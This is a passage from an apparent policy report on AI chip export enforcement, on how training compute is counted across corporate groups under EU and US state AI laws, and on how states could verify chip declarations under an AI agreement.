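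The rush in those weeks was probably an attempt to get ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for South-East Asia from mid-May. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* quotes a message that one defendant allegedly sent the buyer in January: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Until then, exporters needed no licence to sell to this company, so BIS had no licence file on it to check.

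Ting-Wei Sun, a defendant who worked as an outside contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, was still a fugitive in October. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, writes that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027.

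Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It has cut ties with all three men. In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that the buyer was reportedly a Thai company and that the servers reportedly went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

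Prosecutors allege that the sales papers named the wrong end user and that the buyer's warehouse held thousands of the replica servers described earlier. They say the conspirators used the replicas in an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and later in an inspection by the Commerce Department. A delay check would have exposed the replicas because they did not work.

### Shipments through Malaysia and Thailand

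In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida unsealed an indictment describing a much smaller operation. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four people sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the 400 chips had the same combined TPP as roughly 126 H100s. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one containing ten supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s.

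The indictment is only an accusation, and the four defendants gave no public answer when the charges appeared. One did not respond to questions from Fortune (2025), another did not return a message, and the magazine could not reach the other two. Nvidia, quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, said that data centres are too complex to build easily from smuggled chips and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. These obstacles may discourage someone planning a huge cluster, but a buyer of 400 chips can probably manage without Nvidia's help.

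The group allegedly lied about where the chips were going, but the front company's ownership record may have been accurate. Two of the defendants owned and controlled the company, Janford Realtor, so a search for Chinese parent companies might have found nothing wrong. The company's line of business was a better clue. In FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, the US attorney asks why a Tampa property company was sending AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand.

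The group also allegedly received more than $3.89 million in bank transfers from China. In Texas, a man and his company pleaded guilty in a similar case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), more than $50 million of his funding came from companies and individuals tied to China, and his shipping papers described the chips as goods such as adapter cards. A chip registry would not normally include bank transfers, so investigators would have to get those records separately.

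### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is accused of smuggling chips but also seems to have rented them out lawfully. Singapore was still investigating it in late November 2026, and no government appears to have charged it.

People familiar with Megaspeed's business told the Wall Street Journal that the company brought servers to Malaysia and provided lawful offshore computing to Alibaba, according to the Journal's report in Hindustan Times, *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling Nvidia chips to China*. They said some of the servers then went to a technology company in Shanghai in violation of US export controls. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired a US law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

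Alibaba could use the chips in Malaysia without owning or importing any of them. Nvidia knew about the relationship because Megaspeed had described Alibaba as an anchor customer before joining Nvidia's partner programme in November 2023. Cloud companies, however, had no general duty to report their Chinese customers to BIS. The number of chips it used is not public, though Alibaba's share could matter under BIS's contested reading of its 2023 rule.

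#### Who owned and ran Megaspeed

According to company filings reported in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), Megaspeed belongs entirely to Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and the same two Singaporeans are the only listed officers of both. Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023, and accounts of its origins differ. The Journal describes it as the former Singapore unit of a Chinese video-game company. US Senator Tom Cotton (2025), in a letter asking the Commerce Secretary to investigate, called it a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

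The filings also contain little information about who paid for the chips. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, yet its cash-flow statement recorded less than $1 million spent on investments in 2024. Credit from a supplier or customer could explain the difference. But Thairath, a Thai newspaper summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed had not explained where the money for its chips came from, and that US officials were looking into the company's ownership.

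A list of directors can also omit the person in charge. Alice Huang was Megaspeed's managing director only from March to November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Yet Singapore's police investigated her as its former chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The police gave her a warning for playing down her role, but found too little evidence that she had committed offences over the server declarations.

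#### Two investigations of the same company

American and Singaporean officials investigated Megaspeed at the same time, apparently with little contact. The American investigation began in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), and Singapore opened its own in February 2025. Singapore says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS inspected the company. *Alice Huang barred from Singapore and Taiwan after Nvidia scandal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Singapore then asked Washington for information for more than a year and received limited help.

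Singaporean authorities are trying to establish whether servers that companies declared as bound for Malaysia later went elsewhere. Malaysian records may be of limited help because Malaysia required no permit to import AI chips and began requiring one to re-export them only in July 2025. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, brought its own servers into data centres where it was a tenant. Even with a complete list of departures, a customs officer would need to know how many chips had arrived, and which ones, to notice that some had left without a permit. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was checking for re-exports without a permit and had announced no finding of wrongdoing.

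### Chips that TSMC made for someone else

In the alleged Huawei case, the false information came before the chips were made. Since 2020, TSMC has needed a US licence to make advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC chip inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and told the US government about the discovery. Reuters reported that TSMC had also stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, an administrative decision that requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

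CSIS put the alleged quantity at more than 2 million chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two of them and is about 80 percent as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. If every chip had ended up in a working 910C, they would have made a million processors, equal to about 800,000 H100s. This is an upper limit because some would have failed during packaging or testing, but even half of it would be far more than the Florida shipments.

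TSMC presumably knew exactly how many chips it had made, but that count would not have shown who they were really for. To find out, TSMC would have had to compare the design with Huawei's products or follow the chips to the company that packaged them.

### Which records would have helped

The table shows whether an accurate, up-to-date record of each fact would have revealed the problem, assuming the allegations are true. It includes Alibaba's renting for comparison, although the reports describe it as lawful.

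| Case | Place | Owner | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Yes, they were in China | Yes, if it covered resales | Yes | No |
| Florida shipments | Yes, they were in China | Yes, if it covered resales | Yes | No |
| Megaspeed servers sent to Shanghai | Yes, they were in China | Only if ownership changed | Yes | No |
| Alibaba's use of Megaspeed's chips | No, they were in Malaysia | No | Yes | No |
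| TSMC chips for Huawei | No, the named customer was also Chinese | Yes, if it named the real buyer | Yes | Possibly, if it named the final product |

A record of users would have helped in every case, but it is the hardest record to keep, and a smuggler's customer in Shanghai would not fill it in honestly. A reliable location check is more realistic for the smuggling cases because it can show that chips are no longer where they should be, even if no one can identify the final customer.

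The purpose of the work is the least useful fact here, because "training a language model" could accurately describe both the work in Shanghai and work that a Malaysian customer could lawfully do on the same chips.

### Estimates of the total

Court cases include only what investigators have found, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. CNAS used reports of smuggling to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 300,000 to 1.6 million covers two years and counts H100-equivalents, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

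Adding up reported cases can overcount or undercount smuggled chips. A dealer may boast about chips he never had, two newspapers may describe the same shipment, and successful smugglers may never appear in a report. The Super Micro case suggests that the lowest estimates are too low, at least for the two years combined. If most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, that one operation could have moved tens of thousands of chips.

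One could also subtract the chips in a country's data centres from the number it has imported. Suppose a country imported 100,000 chips and its data centres appear to hold 80,000, leaving a gap of 20,000. If each figure could be wrong by 10 percent, imports might be anywhere from 90,000 to 110,000 and installed chips from 72,000 to 88,000, so the gap could be anywhere from 2,000 to 38,000. Some of the missing chips might also be stored in a warehouse until a building has electricity.

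These estimates are easy to misuse when calculating a total for China. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership already includes Huawei's chips but not smuggled ones, so only the smuggled chips should be added to it. Chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia belong in a count of what Chinese companies use, but not in a count of chips located in China.

### Acting on the records

When a record looks wrong, BIS can send an officer to the buyer for an end-use check, either before it grants a licence or after the goods have arrived. BIS had a single export-control officer for all of South-East Asia, the region at the centre of the Super Micro, Florida and Megaspeed cases. The Chip Security Act would produce more location reports for the same small agency to follow up.

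An inspection can have consequences without leading to charges. Nvidia says it put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, the month of the BIS inspection. The listing could stop new deliveries but not recover chips that had already left Malaysia.

BIS also depends on foreign governments, which have their own laws. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It does prosecute fraud, so its prosecutors have to show that someone lied, for instance by telling a supplier that a local company would use the servers.

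Singapore is using fraud charges in a separate case. Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists charges of fraud and money laundering, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that a fifth person was charged in November over 917 servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. Fraud law suits such cases because the false statement may be the only part of the conduct that took place in Singapore. It would be little use against a company that told its supplier the truth and then broke an American rule.

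Cooperation on enforcement may improve. Singapore is working with Washington on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). Taiwan has opened its own investigation of illegal shipments to China and indicted nine people over Nvidia's B300 chips, Tom's Hardware reports.

Each criminal violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. For $510 million worth of servers, that would be just over $1 billion. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Huawei chips. A large company can pay such a fine and has a lot to lose if BIS cuts it off from American goods. The Texas company had almost no assets, according to the prosecutor, so a fine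 would have little effect on it.

#### Paying people to report diversion

The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 to encourage whistleblowing. The version that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025 would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any fines resulting from their information and protect them from retaliation by employers. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. Under the 2025 version, a tip that led to a fine of that size would earn $30 million to $90 million.

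The case for paying informants is strong, because diversion on this scale involves many people. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe a scheme involving company executives, brokers and a logistics firm, any of whom could have told BIS more than an inspector could learn from counting boxes. A salesperson at a distributor might also know that a customer's Singapore office was empty, which no registry would show.

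But large rewards would attract many mistaken and malicious tips, which BIS would have to sort from the useful ones. The reward would also depend on collecting a fine, so someone who reported a server maker with billions of dollars in revenue could become rich, while someone who exposed a shell company with no money might get nothing.

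## Counting training compute across a corporate group

AI safety laws mostly apply to models rather than chips. Once the compute used to train a model passes a reporting threshold, the model's developer has to notify an authority or publish safety information. If a parent company does part of the training and a subsidiary abroad does the rest, someone has to decide whether to add their compute together and which of them is the developer.

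### Two ways to count

A developer can calculate training compute from the model's size and its training data. A language model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So

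training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute.

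The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation (the share of peak speed they actually reach). At 40 percent utilisation, one H100 running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) performs

989.4 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP.

Reaching 10^26 in that time therefore takes about 32,500 H100s. The US limit on remote access applies at 760 H100s, which would reach about 2.3 × 10^24 in the same time.

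The two methods can give different answers for the same model, partly because utilisation is often a guess. The Commission estimates one model's training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP from 370,000 hours of H100 time, assuming 50 percent utilisation, but at 40 percent the result would be 5.3 × 10^23. Chips may also discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, which can increase the work by up to a third. The Commission does not require developers to include this repeated work, but a count based on chip utilisation might include it.

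Lower-precision arithmetic can also raise the operation count. Under the guidelines, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, but the chips work twice as fast at 8 bits, so the same 32,500 chips could perform 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could follow this rule and estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25.

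Developers know their models' size and training data but often keep them secret. An outsider with a cloud company's billing records would have to use the hardware method, and would still need to find out which jobs belonged to which model.

### Who has to report

The 10^26 threshold in American law dates to the 2023 executive order, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. In 2024, BIS proposed regular reporting under the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal never became a rule.

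Three states have since adopted the same number. California passed SB 53 in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the Illinois duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person or company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their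 models internally.

Under SB 53, a developer's affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through other companies. The law does not define control or set an ownership percentage, unlike the 50 percent test for the Entity List. Affiliates affect whether a developer counts as large only through their revenue, and SB 53 has no rule for adding up their compute.

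The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires more information about compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". At 40 percent utilisation, 3,250 H100s could reach that level in 90 days. The model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the main run starts.

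| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who has duties | The provider | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Affiliates' revenue | Not part of the test | Added | Added | Added |
| Affiliates' compute | Added if they train on the provider's behalf | No rule | No separate rule apparent | Possibly added if they act together |
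| Later training | Added | Added | Added | Added |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | No exemption | Covered if the model has a link to the state | Covered if the model has a link to the state |

The New York column relies partly on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, which explains that the RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A London developer that never trained anything in New York could be covered if it offered its model in the state. California's SB 53 has no such wording, but the state would still need some connection with a foreign company to enforce the law against it. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there.

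The state laws use training compute to determine who is covered, but they might not create a record of it. California's transparency report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, requires much the same information. By contrast, a notification to the European Commission must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

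The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. By the end of that month, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can demand documents that show whether a provider is complying and, if the answers are inadequate, run its own evaluation of the model.

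### What counts as training

All three state laws count the compute used in later training as well as in the original run. SB 53 names fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data) and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. However, the definitions are short and leave developers to decide whether less obvious kinds of work count.

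The Commission gives much more detail. As a general rule, the provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later training | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model that the new one learns from |
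| | Exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data |
| | Training separate models that score the new one's answers |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the best 10 without the rest.

The right-hand column leaves out a great deal of computing. A company could spend 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a large "teacher" model and then train a smaller one to imitate it, a technique called distillation. That compute would not count towards the smaller model, even though much of its skill might come from the teacher. The exclusion makes some sense if the teacher is reported, but a company could keep its teacher private.

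### A parent and its subsidiary share the training

Suppose a parent company in California trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would keep about 19,500 H100s busy for 90 days. It sends the model to a wholly owned subsidiary in Canada, which continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The group's revenue is $2 billion a year, and the subsidiary's own revenue is $5 million.

The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it has crossed 10^26. Neither company has done so by itself.

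Under SB 53, the training compute counted for a model includes compute from later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The subsidiary applied such training to the parent's model, so the natural reading is that the finished model is a frontier model and the subsidiary is a frontier developer. The subsidiary is also a large frontier developer, despite its tiny revenue, because the parent's revenue counts.

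But SB 53 also defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". A lawyer could argue that the parent used 6 × 10^25 and the subsidiary 5 × 10^25, so neither qualifies. The lawyer could add that the legislature defined affiliates and used the definition for revenue, and could have used it for compute too. If this argument is right, a group could avoid the law by dividing each training run between two subsidiaries.

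The first reading seems better because it gives effect to the sentence about later training and makes the law harder to evade. The parent's plans might also matter. If it intended from the start to have the subsidiary finish the training, it arguably began training a frontier model itself and simply chose to use the subsidiary's chips. If the parent decided on the extra training a year later, it would be harder to call the parent a frontier developer.

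The Illinois bill deals with this better because, in the Senate's version, a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert". A parent and subsidiary carrying out a joint plan could therefore count as one person that had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the Act's compute threshold includes later training and that its revenue test includes affiliates.

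New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may be able to settle the question without new legislation. The governor's agreement with legislators also distinguishes between affiliated and unaffiliated companies. Her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer explain in an incident report that it has limited knowledge of a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. That suggests a parent should know what its own subsidiary has done to a model.

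The model had passed the EU threshold before the subsidiary was involved. If the subsidiary works on the parent's behalf and the parent sells the finished model in the EU, the Commission would count all the training toward one model. The parent would be the provider, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the subsidiary is acting independently, it falls under the Commission's rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of 6 × 10^25 is 2 × 10^25, and the subsidiary used 5 × 10^25, so it would have to send its own notification. The Commission might then receive a figure of 6 × 10^25 from one company and 5 × 10^25 from another, and miss the total of 1.1 × 10^26 unless an official noticed that both notifications concerned the same model.

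The guidelines don't specify when a subsidiary acts on its parent's behalf. A wholly owned subsidiary that follows its parent's instructions presumably does. In less clear cases, the Commission may consider who controls the model's parameters.

### Four changes to the example

#### A joint venture

A joint venture, rather than a subsidiary, could do the second part of the training, with the parent and a Canadian company each owning half of the venture. The model's total would still be 1.1 × 10^26, but the venture might not be an affiliate of either owner if each could block the other. With revenue of $5 million and no affiliates, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It could then release the model in California without publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, even if its owners had billions in revenue.

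The Illinois Senate's definition of a person includes joint ventures, but the revenue test still depends on control. The European Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, but it may treat the consortium itself as the provider. New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research, so if a university co-owned the venture, whether the law applied could depend on who counted as the developer.

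#### A licensed base model

Suppose instead that an unrelated company performed the first 6 × 10^25 operations of training and licensed the resulting model to the subsidiary. On the natural reading of SB 53, the subsidiary still crosses the 10^26 threshold, because the law counts training on "a preceding foundation model" without specifying whose model. The licensor stays below the threshold.

Under this reading, if the licensed model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, a small firm that fine-tuned it for a week might also count as having trained a frontier model. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted that. The words "the person has used" would protect the small firm, but they would also let a corporate group avoid the threshold by splitting its training among its companies. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* also argues that the law needs to be clearer about modifications by third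 parties.

The Commission's one-third rule handles both cases reasonably, since it leaves out the small firm and covers a company that does a large share of the training. If a licensee can't find out or estimate how much compute went into a systemic-risk model, its limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, that is much lower than the normal limit of 2 × 10^25, so the licensee has a good reason to ask for the compute figure.

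Several companies could modify a model in turn and each stay under the limit. If three unrelated companies each added 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to the original model, its training compute would total 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP, but none of them would have added a third of the original amount. Because it calls the rule "indicative", the Commission could still decide that one of them had changed the model enough to become its provider.

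#### Synthetic data from an affiliate

In this version, the parent does all the training itself, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of its training data comes from a model that belongs to its Canadian subsidiary. That model has 500 billion parameters and writes 45 trillion tokens, of which the parent keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the subsidiary spends

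2 × (5 × 10^11) × (45 × 10^12) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's count for the parent's model is 1.05 × 10^26 if the data stays private and 6 × 10^25 if it is publicly available. The exception for public data is practical, because developers often can't tell whether text they find online came from a model, but it means publishing the data lowers the count without changing the finished model. SB 53 mentions the original training run and later modifications but not data generation, so a developer in California could report a total well under 10^26.

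#### An acquisition halfway through

In the final case, an independent start-up trains the model to 6 × 10^25 operations, and a larger company then buys either the start-up or the model. If the buyer acquires the start-up's shares and the start-up finishes the training, the start-up has used all 1.1 × 10^26 operations itself and is clearly a frontier developer. If the buyer acquires only the model and finishes the training in its own data centres, the two companies have shared the training, which raises the same problem as before.

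The takeover can also make the start-up a large developer. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year but doesn't specify whether that includes the earlier revenue of a company that became an affiliate in July. If that revenue counts, the start-up would have the extra duties as soon as the sale was complete. Otherwise, it might not have them until the next January.

A record of training compute would need a separate entry for each stage of training, listing the company that did the training, its parent at the time, the starting model, the FLOP used and the dates. The clearest legal rule would add up the compute used for each model, whichever companies did the training. Anyone who contributed more than a set share would have to report the total. Companies under common control would count as one contributor.

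### Problems with a fixed threshold

Better algorithms gradually make any fixed threshold outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of skill halved every year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, far below the state thresholds.

Newer models do not always use more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 reportedly took less than GPT-4.5, which the company had released earlier the same year. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, although GPT-5 was more capable overall.

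Companies have far more chips than they did in 2023, so ordinary models pass the older thresholds more often. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies.

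A fixed compute threshold can cover unremarkable models and still miss efficient, capable ones. Raising it spares companies with unremarkable models but misses more of the capable ones. The EU partly addresses this by only presuming that a model above its threshold is among the most advanced. The provider can argue that it is not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has similar capabilities or impact. The Commission does not accept the argument that safety measures have made a model harmless enough to be exempt.

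SB 53's definitions include no similar procedure for individual models. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to National Law Review. These reviews could keep the threshold reasonably current, but the legislature would have to act on the recommendations.

#### Computing after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each question, which doesn't count as training. A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10^16 FLOP to produce an answer of 10,000 tokens, so a company giving a billion such answers a day would use 10^26 FLOP every ten days. Most of those answers would be harmless, but a customer who could afford much longer answers might get better results than the model's training compute suggests.

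Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from use. A model may generate millions of attempted solutions, much as it would for customers, and then learn from the good ones. Chips in different countries can generate the attempts and send them to one central cluster, so several affiliates could do part of the work. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward the training total, but an affiliate's records might list its share as ordinary use.

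### Thresholds for companies

The law could instead apply to a whole corporate group once its spending, revenue or total AI compute reached a certain level. Coverage would then not depend on how the group divided a training run among subsidiaries or whether it called the work training, research or data generation. Companies already combine their subsidiaries' finances in their accounts, which auditors check.

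The $500 million revenue test in the state laws is a limited version of this, but revenue is a poor measure of a company's ability to train a large model. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no revenue could afford that without counting as a large developer.

New York's original bill covered only models that also had compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law dropped this condition. A 10^26 model would have met it at $2 an hour, but if the price of computing had fallen by a third, the same model would have cost about $94 million and the bill would not have covered it.

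A better company threshold would be based on total AI computing capacity. For example, it could apply to groups with enough chips to perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, about 80,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. The five leading developers whose chip use Epoch AI estimated each had at least seven times that many at the end of 2025, so there would be little argument about including them. A smaller company could still train a 10^26 FLOP model on 32,500 H100s without qualifying, and a large online shop might qualify because of the chips it uses for product recommendations. The law would also need to define a corporate group, which raises the same problems with joint ventures and control by contract.

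The two kinds of threshold would work best together. Large groups would record every substantial training run, including those of their subsidiaries, while whether a model must be tested for dangerous capabilities would depend on the model. A compute threshold for individual models would still be needed for smaller companies.

Congress may still change the state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that a reworked version of the federal FRONTIER Act would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. The bill would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. In a group that works this way, one affiliate's model might write the training data, run the experiments and score the results for another affiliate's model. Under the Commission's guidelines,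 only some of that compute would count towards the new model.

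## How states could check each other's declarations

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Each government would declare its AI chips and what they were used for, and neither would trust the other's declaration without checking it. American export licence files would not be enough for these checks, because China has no reason to trust them and they omit the chips that Huawei makes.

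Inspectors would have to check both that a state had declared all its chips and that those chips were used only for the declared work. A state could open every declared data centre to inspectors while training a forbidden model on undeclared chips elsewhere, or it could declare every chip but lie about what 20,000 of them were used for in March.

### Balancing the books

To check that a list of chips is complete, inspectors can do what an accountant does with a warehouse's stock. For each model of chip,

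made + imported − exported − destroyed − installed at declared sites = unexplained remainder.

Say a country has made 1,000,000 chips of one model, imported 200,000, exported 350,000, destroyed 30,000 and installed 790,000. That leaves 30,000. If inspectors find 22,000 of these in warehouses, 8,000 are still missing.

Each number needs some evidence that the country does not control. Inspectors or cameras at the factories could count production, and sampled inspections could check the number installed. Other countries' import records would check the exports. If those records showed 340,000 arrivals instead of 350,000, the remainder would rise to 18,000.

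The weakest numbers are those for chips made before the agreement, which rest on company records that nobody was checking at the time.

Public data allow a very rough accounting of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for AI agreements, starts from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips, which appears to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to a named company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would still be a concern, since a million H100s at 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations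 in three days.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A balance can show that chips are missing but not where they are. Satellite images can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, with an array of cooling towers or large chillers beside it. That equipment would stand out, because only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

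At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like the chillers on a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records also can't reliably identify data centres, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can draw a similarly steady load day and night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit those above 10 megawatts.

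These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. Combining methods also helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellite images, power records and whistleblowers each independently had a 60 percent chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94 percent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a small site is harder to find by every method.

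### Shavit's training records

A state that found every chip would still not know what the chips had been used for. Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips themselves store evidence of their use.

During training, each chip holds part of the model in memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work and copy the parameters held there. It would then calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the copy changes. The firmware would save the hash in storage that the owner could not alter, and the owner would keep the copy. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and check the chips for tampering.

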